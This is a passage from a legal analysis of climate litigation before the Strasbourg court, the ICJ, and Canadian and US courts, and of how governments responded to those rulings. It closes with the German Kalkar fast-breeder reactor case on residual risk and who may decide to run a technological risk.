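On the same day, the court dismissed *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, which had the more obvious link to the future. Six young Portuguese people, aged 8 to 21 when they applied in 2020, had sued their own country and 32 others after the forest fires of 2017. They complained of heat, smoke and anxiety about their futures. All seventeen judges declared the application inadmissible, so the court never considered whether any of the 33 states was doing enough.

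The claim against the other 32 states failed because the Convention protects people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. The applicants argued that a government's control over emissions that harm people in Portugal should be enough to establish jurisdiction. The judges replied that anyone in the world affected by a European country's emissions could then sue it in Strasbourg. They said states would be unable to foresee to whom they owed duties, and the Convention would become a global climate treaty.

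Portugal did have jurisdiction over the applicants, but they had not sued in any Portuguese court, and the Convention requires people to try domestic remedies first. The applicants said that children of modest means could not be expected to run lawsuits in 33 countries. This argument was fair for the other 32 countries but weak for Portugal, where the law recognises a right to a healthy environment and allows lawsuits in the general interest. The judges therefore thought a remedy there was worth trying.

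The applicants' age played no part in the outcome. The older women were able to win in Strasbourg because they had first spent four years losing in the Swiss courts. The ruling on jurisdiction matters more for other dangers that cross borders. Under the Convention, a person put at risk by a foreign government's carelessness usually has no claim against that government. The German judges had left a similar question open when people in Bangladesh and Nepal complained.

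### How Switzerland responded

Judgments of the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber are final, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, so Switzerland could not appeal. In June 2024 both houses of its parliament adopted declarations, without legal force, that accused the court of "judicial activism". They called on the government to tell the Council of Europe that Switzerland saw no reason to take further action, because its climate policy already met the requirements. The lower house adopted its declaration by 111 votes to 72.

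The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, gave a more polite response on 28 August 2024. Swissinfo reports that the Council criticised the judges' broad interpretation of the Convention, denied that Swiss climate policy was inadequate, and pointed to new laws. It also opposed giving associations a wider right to sue over the climate. But it affirmed that Switzerland would stay in the Convention, although some politicians wanted to leave. *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* (Heri, 2025) describes Swiss responses to the ruling that ranged from celebration to calls for withdrawal.

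The government's claim to have complied then went to the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how governments respond to Strasbourg judgments. The committee consists of the member states' foreign ministers, but their deputies do most of the work. It has examined the Swiss case three times.

In March 2025 the Committee took note of a first Swiss carbon budget and of new laws, including a revised CO2 Act with targets and measures up to 2030. It asked for more information on progress and the method behind the budget, as Swissinfo's *Council of Europe notes Swiss progress on climate goals* reports.

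At its second review, in September 2025, the Committee strongly welcomed Switzerland's new framework of laws and closed its examination of adaptation measures and procedural safeguards, but it kept the case open (Council of Europe, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025). It invited Switzerland to consider an independent national body to monitor climate policy and make recommendations, and to make sure that Swiss courts could hear climate cases properly.

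In that decision, the Committee said Switzerland had adopted the framework after the judgment. But parliament had passed the revised CO2 Act on 15 March 2024, more than three weeks before the judgment, and voters had approved the neutrality target in 2023. As in the Netherlands, much of what looks like compliance was already under way.

The Committee was also generous about the carbon budget. It noted that Switzerland had, "by a method of its choice", quantified the emissions that correspond to its own measures and timetable. A budget calculated this way adds up what the government already plans to emit. It can show whether the country is keeping to its plan, but not whether the plan is too weak, because any plan would fit its own budget. The budget in the German case, by contrast, started from the global one. According to Anliker (2026), *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil*, a press statement by the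 KlimaSeniorinnen and Greenpeace, the KlimaSeniorinnen had given the Committee a budget for 1.5°C that also started from the global one. The Committee did not require Switzerland to use it.

The government then declined the main invitation, telling the Committee on 30 September 2026 that it would not set up an independent climate council. Boillet and Blattner see this as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. The association, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, had changed its argument early that year. In its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026), it argued to the Committee that Switzerland would miss its own target for 2030.

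The Committee partly agreed. In a decision published on 4 December 2026, it found a risk that Switzerland would miss the target under present plans and asked the authorities how they would reach it (news agency report in Südostschweiz, *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*). It welcomed an outside expert report that the government had commissioned on monitoring its climate policy. The Committee also wants to know exactly how the government plans to strengthen existing instruments. It refused to close the case and will return to it by December 2027, according to Blick's *«Aînées pour le climat»* (2026).

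By then, more than three and a half years will have passed since the judgment, and three will remain until the end of 2030. If the target turns out to be out of reach, the Committee may learn this too late for Switzerland to do much about it.

### What the Committee can do to a government that objects

The Committee's ordinary tools are questions, deadlines and publicity. It can also adopt an interim resolution, a more formal decision for complex situations that need special attention. The Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR rulings* (2026) explains that the Committee closes a case by a final resolution once it considers that the state has done everything the judgment requires. Only the Committee can close a case, so the Swiss parliament could not end the matter by declaring it over.

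If a state refuses to obey a final judgment, two-thirds of the Committee can ask the court to rule that the state has broken its duty to comply. The Committee has done this very rarely. It can go further and suspend or expel a member state, but it is very unlikely to do so over a state's failure to set up a climate council.

The case of Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and philanthropist detained since 2017, shows that even the strongest procedure can fail. In 2019 the court called for his release. In 2022, at the Committee's request, it ruled that Türkiye had failed to comply, and in August 2026 it issued a third judgment. In the Council of Europe's *Kavala v. Türkiye* (2026), adopted that September, the Committee deplored that he was still in detention. Türkiye only had to release one man to comply, whereas cutting a country's emissions takes new laws, money and decades, and there is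 more room for honest disagreement about whether a state has done it.

Switzerland is also harder to confront than Türkiye because it says it has already complied, rather than refusing to. The infringement procedure is much better suited to open defiance than to a government that sends polite reports, and the judgment left so much to the state's discretion that the Committee would struggle to identify the exact order Switzerland was disobeying. The Committee is also made up of governments, many of which might miss their own climate targets.

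One advantage of a Strasbourg judgment over a national political promise is that it binds the state whoever governs. Switzerland has not tested this, because the same four parties have shared the Federal Council for decades and the resistance came from a continuing government. But if the cabinet changed, the case would stay open, and the new ministers would have to answer the same questions by December 2027.

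A hostile government could leave the Convention with six months' notice, but leaving would not cancel its existing obligations. The Committee still supervises judgments against Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, though supervision does not ensure that Russia complies.

The more promising route is probably back through the Swiss courts. The Strasbourg judges also found, unanimously, that Switzerland had breached Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because its courts had not seriously examined the association's complaint. Swiss judges apply the Convention directly. They normally have to apply federal statutes, even ones they think are unconstitutional, but the Federal Supreme Court generally gives the Convention priority over those statutes. An association that wins there will have an order from judges whom ministers usually obey. In 2025 the Committee asked for reports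 on how Swiss case law develops, presumably for this reason.

### The International Court of Justice's opinion

The International Court of Justice's opinion of 23 July 2025 was advisory, so there was no defendant. The UN General Assembly had requested it in March 2023, after a campaign started by law students in the Pacific and taken up by the island state of Vanuatu. The Assembly asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm. All fifteen judges agreed on the answers.

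The International Court of Justice issues binding judgments in disputes between states when both have accepted its jurisdiction. If one state ignores a judgment, the other can turn to the UN Security Council. The court also issues advisory opinions in response to questions from UN bodies, but these are not binding and do not order any action.

The rules that the judges describe, however, already bind states. A government that rejects the opinion is relying on later judges to read those rules differently, and they often would not. In 2021, in a dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that findings in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinions carry no less weight than those in its judgments, because the judges reach them with the same rigour.

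Several large emitters had argued that the climate treaties contain everything international law requires of states on climate change. The court disagreed and held that general rules apply alongside the treaties. The main obligations come from these sources:

| What the state must do | Where the duty comes from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and update national climate plans, each more ambitious than the last | Paris Agreement | Parties to it |
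| Use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system | Customary international law | All states |
| Cooperate with other states in good faith | Climate treaties and customary law | Treaty parties; all states under customary law |
| Stop a breach and make good the damage it caused | Customary rules on state responsibility | All states |

Under the Paris Agreement each state writes its own climate plan, but the International Court of Justice found that states have less freedom over the content than many governments had concluded. It treated 1.5°C as the temperature goal that the parties had agreed on, and said that each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to that goal. A state must produce and maintain a plan and make a proper effort to meet it, but does not have to guarantee success.

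### The customary duty to prevent harm

The duty to prevent significant environmental harm is older than the climate treaties. It began with disputes between neighbouring countries, such as one over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farms in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s. The International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty also covers the climate, where the harm comes from every country. It therefore rejected the idea that a state escapes the duty because its emissions are only part of the cause.

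The duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, and the size of that risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. A state meets the duty through due diligence, which means taking the measures that a responsible government in its position would take. A state that does so has not broken the law, even if the harm occurs. This resembles the limits that the Dutch Supreme Court placed on the duty to protect in *Urgenda*.

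What counts as diligent depends on the circumstances. The judges considered the available science and technology, international standards, and what the country can afford. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. States must assess the risks of planned activities, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. The court called for a stringent standard because climate change is so dangerous and its causes are so well established.

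A state's duty of due diligence also covers the conduct of private companies. Emissions from a privately owned coal mine are not in themselves the state's act, but the state can break its duty by failing to regulate the mine. The court said that granting exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels may amount to a wrongful act. The rule is of some interest for AI because it makes a government answer for failing to control a risky private activity, although the duty itself protects the environment.

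The customary duty matters most for governments that want to leave the climate treaties. The court said that full, good-faith compliance with treaty obligations suggests that a state is also meeting the customary duty. A state outside the treaties must prove its diligence in some other way. A state that left the Paris Agreement would therefore no longer have to submit a plan, but it would still have a duty to prevent harm.

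States owe these duties to the whole international community or, under the treaties, to all the other parties. International lawyers call them obligations *erga omnes*. A country that has not yet suffered measurable damage can therefore demand that another stop a breach, but it can seek compensation only for the states or people who were harmed. It still needs a court with jurisdiction over the other state, and many large emitters have not given the International Court of Justice general jurisdiction over them.

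Compensation would be harder to win than the headlines in July 2025 suggested, because a claimant has to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful conduct and the damage. The court said this is possible for climate change but has to be established case by case.

The question put to the International Court of Justice covered future generations, but the court's answer gave them less than campaigners had hoped. The court accepted intergenerational equity, the idea that each generation holds the planet in trust for the next, as a guide to interpreting other rules. States must give due regard to the interests of future generations and to the long-term effects of their policies. But the judges did not treat the idea as a separate obligation that a state could breach, and they did not say that the unborn hold rights. A lawyer can use the idea to argue that a vague duty of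 diligence should be read strictly, but it has little legal effect without such a duty.

### How courts have used the opinion

In September 2025, within two months of the opinion, the Council of Europe cited it in a decision on the supervision of the Swiss case. The Council treated the opinion as evidence of a growing international consensus, and reminded Switzerland that protecting people from climate change is a legal obligation under international law as well as the Convention. That October, the Strasbourg court drew on the opinion in *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, holding that a state must assess the emissions from oil production before approving it, including those from burning the oil abroad. Norway still won, because it could make that assessment at a later stage of the licensing process.

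In the Netherlands, the Hague District Court took the opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) into account in its Bonaire judgment of January 2026, together with *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The opinion also helps Greenpeace in the appeal, because the ICJ said that decisions at UN climate conferences can carry legal weight when they express what the parties agree a treaty means.

A country's constitution determines how far its judges can enforce the customary duty. In Germany, Article 25 of the Basic Law places the general rules of international law above ordinary statutes, so a claimant could in principle invoke the duty to challenge an act of parliament. Dutch judges can set aside statutes that conflict with treaties, but not statutes that conflict only with unwritten custom. The Dutch parliament could therefore override the customary duty in domestic law by passing a clear enough statute,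 and the Netherlands would then be answerable for the breach only to other states.

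## Canada and the United States: repealed targets and refused remedies

In November 2025, days before a court was due to examine Ontario's climate target, the province repealed the law that required it to have one. Seven young people had been challenging the target for six years and had recently won an appeal. The judges had based their ruling on the repealed law.

### Mathur: a target Ontario had chosen to set

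After taking office in Ontario in 2018, Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives scrapped the province's cap-and-trade system, which made industry pay for its emissions. Their Cap and Trade Cancellation Act obliged the government to set an emissions target and prepare a climate plan. The new target was 30 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. The previous Liberal government had aimed for 37 per cent below 1990 levels. According to CTV News, the young claimants presented evidence that the change could add 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

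In *Mathur v Ontario*, the claimants relied on two sections of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. Section 7 protects life, liberty and security of the person. A government may take these away only in line with "principles of fundamental justice", which rule out arbitrary or grossly disproportionate measures. Section 15 guarantees equality, and they argued that a weak emissions target discriminates against the young.

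Justice Marie-Andrée Vermette agreed with much of their case in 2023 but dismissed it. *A Landmark Decision in Canadian Charter-based Climate Litigation* (Olszynski, Koshan and colleagues, 2024) sets out her reasoning. To keep warming to 1.5°C, the world needed to cut emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030. For Ontario, that meant a cut of about 52 per cent from 2005 levels, so its 30 per cent target covered only 58 per cent of what was needed. Ontario emitted 202.4 million tonnes in 2005, so its target allowed 141.7 million in 2030, while a 52 per cent cut would have allowed about 97 million. Vermette found that the gap had no apparent scientific basis. She rejected the province's argument that its emissions were too small to matter, holding that its contribution to the danger was real and measurable.

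The claimants lost because Vermette thought they were asserting a positive right, meaning a right to make the state act. Canadian courts have mostly read the Charter as protecting people from interference by the state. Vermette compared the case to *Gosselin*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2002 that section 7 did not guarantee an adequate standard of living, even where a province already ran a welfare scheme. The equality claim failed for a related reason. Vermette accepted that young people suffer more from climate change, but reasoned that climate change causes that inequality and the target merely leaves it in place.

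In October 2024 the Court of Appeal for Ontario set this judgment aside. The three judges said the claimants were not asking for a new positive duty, because Ontario had "voluntarily assumed" a duty to fight climate change when it passed the 2018 Act. Any target it set under that Act had to comply with the Charter. They relied partly on *Chaoulli*, a 2005 health care case, which they took to mean that nobody can demand a government scheme under section 7, but any scheme the government creates must respect Charter rights. They left the lower court to decide whether Ontario's target did so. On 1 May 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the province's appeal.

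This reasoning let the judges avoid the dispute over positive rights, and Olszynski and colleagues welcomed it. They suspected that people overstated the risk that it would tempt governments to repeal their climate laws instead of improving them. They reasoned that governments had international commitments to keep, investors wanted climate rules, and large emitters might want them too, as a defence against lawsuits. Ontario repealed its climate rules thirteen months later.

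### One sentence in a budget bill

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Report on Progress to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), released on 1 October 2025, found that the province was set to miss its target under the 2018 Act by a wider margin than it had previously reported. On 6 November the government announced the repeal at the end of its autumn economic statement. CP24 (2025) reported that Finance Minister Peter Bethlenfalvy said it would "focus on outcomes and not targets". The premier's office also cited American tariffs and economic uncertainty.

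The repeal became law on 27 November and took effect the same day. It is a single sentence in the first of eighteen schedules to the Government of Ontario's *Plan to Protect Ontario Act (Budget Measures), 2025 (No. 2)* (2025). Other schedules deal with school taxes, pensions and a tax credit for small brewers. The Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre at the University of Toronto that had intervened in the case, objected in its *Statement on Ontario's Attempts to Avoid its Climate Change Obligations* that the government had also limited the time for debate.

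The province then argued that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. The claimants asked the Court of Appeal to reopen its 2024 judgment. The court refused on 5 August 2026, but the lower court judge may still hear the case despite the repeal, with new evidence and argument (Polyzogopoulos, *Court of Appeal Summaries*, 2026). Canadian judges can decide a moot case if they see good reason to. As of 7 August, the hearing had no date (The Pointer, *Ford government will return to court in youth-led charter challenge*, 2026).

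A ruling that the old target was unconstitutional would now have little practical effect, since Ontario no longer has to set any target. The Court of Appeal held only that any target the province sets must comply with the Charter. A government can meet that condition by improving its target or by having none, and having none is easier. Under this rule, a province with a weak climate law is more vulnerable to a court challenge than a province with no climate law.

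The claimants could attack the repeal itself, but the precedents are mixed. In *Ferrel v Ontario* (1998), the same Court of Appeal upheld a new government's repeal of its predecessor's employment equity law, reasoning that a legislature may repeal a law it had no duty to pass. In *Dunmore v Ontario* (2001), however, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for farm workers whom that government had excluded from labour law, because they could hardly exercise their freedom to form unions without legal protection. The Mathur claimants would have to show that their lives and security similarly depend on climate legislation. Olszynski and colleagues thought a repeal would be the right time to claim a positive duty.

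The same Ford government that repealed the target had passed the 2018 Act and, as The Narwhal points out, had relied on it at the Supreme Court of Canada when arguing that Ontario did not need a federal carbon price. It repealed the target once it had lost that argument and the target had become a legal liability. German environmental groups could argue that weakening their climate law breached Article 20a of the constitution, but Canada's Charter has no equivalent clause.

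### La Rose: a constitutional claim against Ottawa

Another group of young Canadians is asking for the positive duty that the Court of Appeal avoided. The fifteen claimants were between 10 and 19 when they sued the federal government in October 2019, according to Savard's *La Rose Heads to Trial* (2026). Their original claim concerned the rights of "all present and future children and youth in Canada", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Cecilia La Rose et al. v. The King et al*. The claim relied on sections 7 and 15 and on the public trust, the idea that a government holds shared resources such as water and air for the public.

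The Federal Court threw out the whole claim in October 2020. In December 2023, the Federal Court of Appeal let the claimants rewrite and pursue the section 7 part but not the equality part, which was the argument most directly concerned with later generations. Justice Donald Rennie saw that argument as a complaint about future inequality and unfairness between generations, which was outside the court's powers.

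The rewritten claim challenges the Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act of 2021 and the government's plan for 2030. The Act requires the government to set interim targets for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 and to prepare plans for meeting them. The 2030 target is a 40 to 45 per cent cut in emissions. *Youth Climate Activists In Canada Are Putting Their Federal Government On Trial* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Canada is far from meeting it and that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government has scrapped or weakened many of the planned measures. The claimants want the court to declare that the government has violated their rights and to order it to prepare and carry out a science-based "climate recovery plan".

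The trial began in Vancouver on 26 October 2026 before Justice Simon Fothergill. Ottawa's main defence is that section 7 imposes no duty to protect people from climate change. Its lawyer, BJ Wray, told the court that the Charter "was never intended to solve existential crises". This is Ottawa's strongest defence, because no Canadian court has recognised such a duty. *Gosselin* weakens it, however, because the Supreme Court said there that section 7 might one day support positive duties in special circumstances. The claimants also argue that Ottawa's own decisions contribute to the danger, so their case does not rely only on its failure to act.

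Ottawa also argues that climate change is a global problem that Canada cannot solve alone. Drugmand reports that when Wray said the government was not inflicting the harm, the judge asked, "At all?" The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2021, when it upheld federal carbon pricing and refused to treat one province's emissions as harmless just because the whole world emits. In *La Rose*, the climate scientist Simon Donner compared countries to factories that all dump mercury into one lake, where nobody asks which factory's mercury killed the fish. However, he also accepted that no single country can hold warming to 1.5°C, so a judge could order Canada to do its share but not to secure a safe climate.

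Ottawa also argues that the 2021 Act is purely procedural, requiring the government to publish targets and plans but not to make any particular emissions cut or meet its targets. Even if that is correct, it answers only part of the case, because the government could comply with the Act and still protect people's lives too weakly to satisfy the constitution.

Finally, the government says that climate policy is a matter for politics. Klein (2026), a critic of the government, replies in *La Rose v His Majesty the King* that claimants too young to vote cannot use the political process. That reply was stronger in 2019. The youngest claimants are now about 17 and most of the group can vote, so it applies more to today's children and to people not yet born.

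The trial also showed how hard it would be to design an order. *Youth v. Canada*, a daily log of the trial kept by the claimants' supporters at Our Children's Trust, records that the engineer Mark Jacobson testified on the fourth day that Canada could run entirely on renewable energy by 2050. Government lawyers asked what the country should build first, where, and which fossil fuel plants it should close. Jacobson answered that the best path was up to policymakers. His answer supports an order that sets a goal and leaves the means to ministers, as in *Urgenda*, but someone still has to choose the goal. Another witness, Kirsten Zickfeld, put Canada's fair share of the remaining carbon budget at zero or less, but a court can hardly order a country to stop emitting at once.

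The court finished hearing evidence on 20 November. Closing arguments are due in the week of 22 February 2027, and Klein expects a decision later that year. A win would probably lead to appeals, so the claimants may be in their thirties before they know whether section 7 imposes the duty.

### The suit under the Accountability Act

Sophia Mathur, the lead claimant against Ontario, is also suing the federal government. On 15 June 2026 she, two other activists, the group Environmental Defence and an association of doctors asked the Federal Court to review the government's plan for 2030. They argue that recent policy changes have left Canada without a credible way to meet its target. They want the court either to order the government to bring the plan into line with the 2021 Act or to declare the plan unlawful.

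Ottawa asked the court to throw out the case, arguing that judges have no power to order steps towards the emissions target. Justice Patrick Gleeson refused on 18 September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge rejects federal bid to quash case over greenhouse gas emission targets* (2026), he held that the government had not met the high bar for striking out a case at this stage, which means only that the claim is not hopeless.

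The claimants have an unhelpful precedent. In 2007 opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act over the objections of Stephen Harper's minority government. The Act required a plan for meeting Canada's obligations under the Kyoto climate treaty. The government published a plan that openly fell short, and Friends of the Earth sued. In 2008 the Federal Court held that the adequacy of the plan was not justiciable, and the appeal court agreed. After Harper won a majority, parliament repealed the Act in 2012, also in a large budget bill.

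The 2021 Act is more detailed than the earlier law, and this time the government proposed it, so the judges may treat the two laws differently. The Canadian case depends on whether the 2021 Act, like the German Climate Change Act, requires a plan with enough measures to reach the target. Ottawa described the Act as purely procedural in *La Rose*, which suggests it will argue the same here. Even a clear win under the Act would last only until Parliament repealed it. *La Rose* is harder to win, but Parliament could not undo a victory in that case by ordinary repeal.

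### Juliana: an injury the court said it could not relieve

Our Children's Trust had already backed a similar claim in the United States. In August 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon, and the climate scientist James Hansen joined the case as guardian for future generations. The plaintiffs alleged that the government had promoted fossil fuels for decades through permits, subsidies and leases of public land, although it knew the danger. They argued that this violated the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process. They asked the court to order the government to prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess carbon dioxide.

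In 2016 Ann Aiken, the trial judge in *Juliana v. United States*, recognised a constitutional right to a climate system capable of sustaining human life and allowed the case to proceed. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations had very different climate policies, but all three tried to stop the case because they did not want judges supervising national energy policy.

A claimant in a United States federal court must show a concrete injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and redressability, meaning that a court order could relieve the injury. In January 2020 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that *Juliana* failed the last requirement. Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for the majority, accepted the first two. One claimant had left home because of water scarcity, and another had repeatedly evacuated because of floods. The United States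 had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012, and federal policy had contributed to them. The majority also assumed, without deciding, that the constitutional right existed.

Redressability required an order that was likely to reduce the claimants' injuries and was within the court's power to grant. The majority doubted that an order would reduce the injuries, because the claimants' own experts said that stopping climate change required transforming the energy system of the United States, and perhaps that of the whole industrialised world. But it based its decision on the limits of the court's power. It reasoned that judges would have to decide whether the government's plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades, with no standard in the Constitution to guide them. Merely declaring that the government had broken the law would not reduce anyone's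 injury. The majority reached this conclusion "reluctantly" and told the claimants to take their case to politicians and voters, although some of them had been too young to vote when they sued.

Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences while an asteroid approached. She argued that the harm was redressable even if an order could only slow it, especially if a small delay might avert an irreversible change. Courts had supervised school desegregation and prison reform for years without a complete design in advance, so she thought they could also order a plan and leave its contents to the government. She based the right on a principle she found in the structure of the Constitution, that the government may not wilfully destroy the nation, which is not specific to the climate.

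Staton was more persuasive on whether partial relief counts. A court that required a complete remedy could never hear a case about a danger with several causes, and the Dutch Supreme Court had rejected that requirement in *Urgenda* a month earlier. The majority had a better argument about standards because, unlike the Dutch judges, it had no treaty duty or officially endorsed figure to work from. But that was a reason to refuse a detailed order, and it explains less well why the majority also refused a declaration.

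The plaintiffs later asked for little more than a declaration. Aiken allowed them to amend their claim in 2023, but in May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case, saying that its earlier ruling had settled the point. On 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, ending the case after nearly ten years without a trial.

In a later case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, young people challenged three of President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. Judges are more used to blocking orders than to supervising a new energy policy, but in October 2025 a federal judge in Montana dismissed the case, relying on *Juliana*. In June 2026, Inside Climate News reported that an appeals court had affirmed the dismissal.

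### DeShaney and the missing duty to protect

A claimant who overcame the redressability problem would still have to show that the government owed a duty to protect. The general rule under the United States Constitution, which comes from a child abuse case, is that the government owes no such duty.

Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. They noted suspicious injuries but left the boy with his father. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued the county. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. It held that the Due Process Clause limits what the state may do to people but does not oblige it to protect them from each other. Wisconsin could create such a duty through its own law.

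Courts recognise two exceptions. First, the state must protect people it holds against their will, such as prisoners and patients committed to a mental hospital, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves. The second exception, called state-created danger, comes from the Supreme Court's remark in *DeShaney* that the county had played no part in creating the danger to Joshua and had not made him more vulnerable to it. Many lower courts inferred that a state is liable if it does create or worsen a danger.

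In the Ninth Circuit, the claimant must show that an affirmative act by officials exposed them to a danger they would not otherwise have faced, and that the officials were deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. In *Kennedy v. City of Ridgefield* (2006), a woman had accused a teenage neighbour of molesting her daughter. A police officer promised to warn her before telling the boy's family, but told them first. That night the boy shot the woman and killed her husband. The appeals court allowed her claim to proceed.

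Aiken relied on this exception in *Juliana* because the claimants said the government had helped to create the danger. The exception is still an uncertain basis for a claim about a national risk. The Supreme Court has never clearly adopted it, the Fifth Circuit has declined to, and some other appeals courts require a specific victim or a small, identifiable group. It also covers only what officials do, so leasing land to a coal company might count, but failing to regulate the company would not.

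Mandatory wording in a statute doesn't necessarily help either. Colorado law required police to enforce restraining orders. A father took his three daughters in breach of one, the police did nothing for hours despite the mother's calls, and he killed the girls. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mother had no constitutional entitlement to enforcement. So if a federal agency does nothing while a company builds something dangerous, the people at risk will usually have to sue the company, as in the Californian suit against AI companies, unless a statute lets them sue the agency.

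### Held v. Montana: a right written into a state constitution

Montana is different because its 1972 constitution gives everyone a right to "a clean and healthful environment" and obliges the state to maintain and improve it "for present and future generations". Sixteen young people sued the state under these provisions in 2020. Their trial in June 2023 ended early, after about a week, according to TAG24's *Montana youth climate trial ends early after historic week of testimony*. Judge Kathy Seeley ruled for them that August.

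In December 2024 the Montana Supreme Court upheld that judgment six to one. It held that the right includes a stable climate system and struck down a law that forbade state agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines and power plants. The state argued that its emissions made no difference to a global problem. The judges replied that Montana could not excuse its own violation of the constitution by pointing to others doing the same. The dissenter, Justice Jim Rice, thought the claimants should have challenged a particular project.

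State courts do not have to apply the federal rules on standing. That helped the claimants, as did their choice of remedy. They had originally also asked for a plan to reduce Montana's emissions, but Seeley rejected that request in 2021, citing the limits of her power. By the trial, they mainly wanted to remove a prohibition, which a judge can do without designing an energy policy. The ruling therefore does not require Montana to cut any emissions, and agencies may now consider the emissions from a new coal mine and still approve it.

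In May 2025 Montana's governor signed three laws that narrowed the ruling's effect. One declared environmental reviews purely procedural, so they give an agency no power to refuse a permit. Another set rules for assessing greenhouse gases but largely excluded indirect emissions, such as those from burning Montana coal elsewhere. The third barred the state from adopting air quality standards stricter than federal ones. Most of the original claimants returned to court that December to challenge all three laws.

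Montana's legislature had much less freedom than Ontario's. It could rewrite the rules for reviews, but it could not remove the right without a two-thirds vote and the approval of the voters. The claimants can therefore use the 2024 judgment against the new laws. They must now show that the right gives agencies some power or duty to act on a review's findings, which the court did not need to decide in the first case.

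## Technological catastrophe in court: a reactor, a particle collider and frontier AI

Most of the governments in the climate cases accepted that the danger was real and argued about how much they had to do. When a technology could cause an enormous disaster but probably never will, judges must instead decide how small a chance of disaster the law may ignore, and whose estimate of that chance to accept. German judges faced this problem over a nuclear reactor in the 1970s. Courts in several countries later faced an extreme version over a particle collider, and a court in San Francisco has had a case about AI since November 2026.

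### Kalkar: who may decide to run a risk

On 18 December 1972, German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The station was designed as a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. The fuel is plutonium, which is highly toxic and can be used in bombs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked.

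Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and it contained nothing specific about fast breeders. In August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster concluded that the section was unconstitutional insofar as it let officials license fast breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of that decision, lists the grounds as the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The judges thought parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria for a technology with such consequences, and they referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

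In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act, although it accepted much of the principle behind the objection. It held that only parliament may decide whether to permit nuclear energy and set the basic licensing rules, because these decisions affect people's freedom and living conditions so deeply. But the court found that parliament had already decided, because the Act covered fast breeders too. The Act did not also need a clause expressly accepting the risks.

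The constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine such a decision if unforeseen developments undermine its basis. The judges did not think parliament had to do so yet, since Kalkar was only a prototype and parliament would not decide on large-scale use before the 1990s. Only the future would show whether the technology was useful or harmful. Until then the government and parliament had to judge, because the law contained no criteria by which a court could do so instead.

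The court did impose a duty of vigilance. When there is reasonable doubt that a danger will materialise, every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise it in time and counter it by constitutional means. Parliament must act once the responsible political bodies judge that the danger has become somewhat probable. This weakens the duty, because the bodies that owe it largely decide when it arises.

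The judges also had to decide whether section 7 was too vague. They compared three ways for a statute to set a safety standard. It can refer to generally recognised technical rules. A court then only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind new technology. It can refer to the state of the art, which keeps up better but is harder to establish. Or, like section 7, it can refer to existing scientific knowledge. Under this third standard, officials must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it.

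The court called this approach a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The required level of safety rises as scientists learn more, without any amendment to the Act. A fixed list of rules would have been more predictable, but the judges thought it would make people less safe. Officials, and courts if somebody sues, have to decide what the standard requires at any given time.

No standard, however strict, can exclude an accident with absolute certainty. The judges held that the Act demands the best possible protection, and that the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it must be. They attributed any uncertainty beyond the limits of practical reason to the limits of human knowledge, and held that all citizens have to bear it because nobody can escape it. German lawyers call this the residual risk. Without some limit on the protection required, no government could license any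 technology, but this limit is hard to apply because somebody has to decide where practical reason ends.

The court left the decision to politics, and the farmer failed to stop the reactor. The builders finished it in 1985, but by then the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to give up nuclear energy, and the plant never received its operating permit. The project ended in March 1991 for political reasons, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the reactor.

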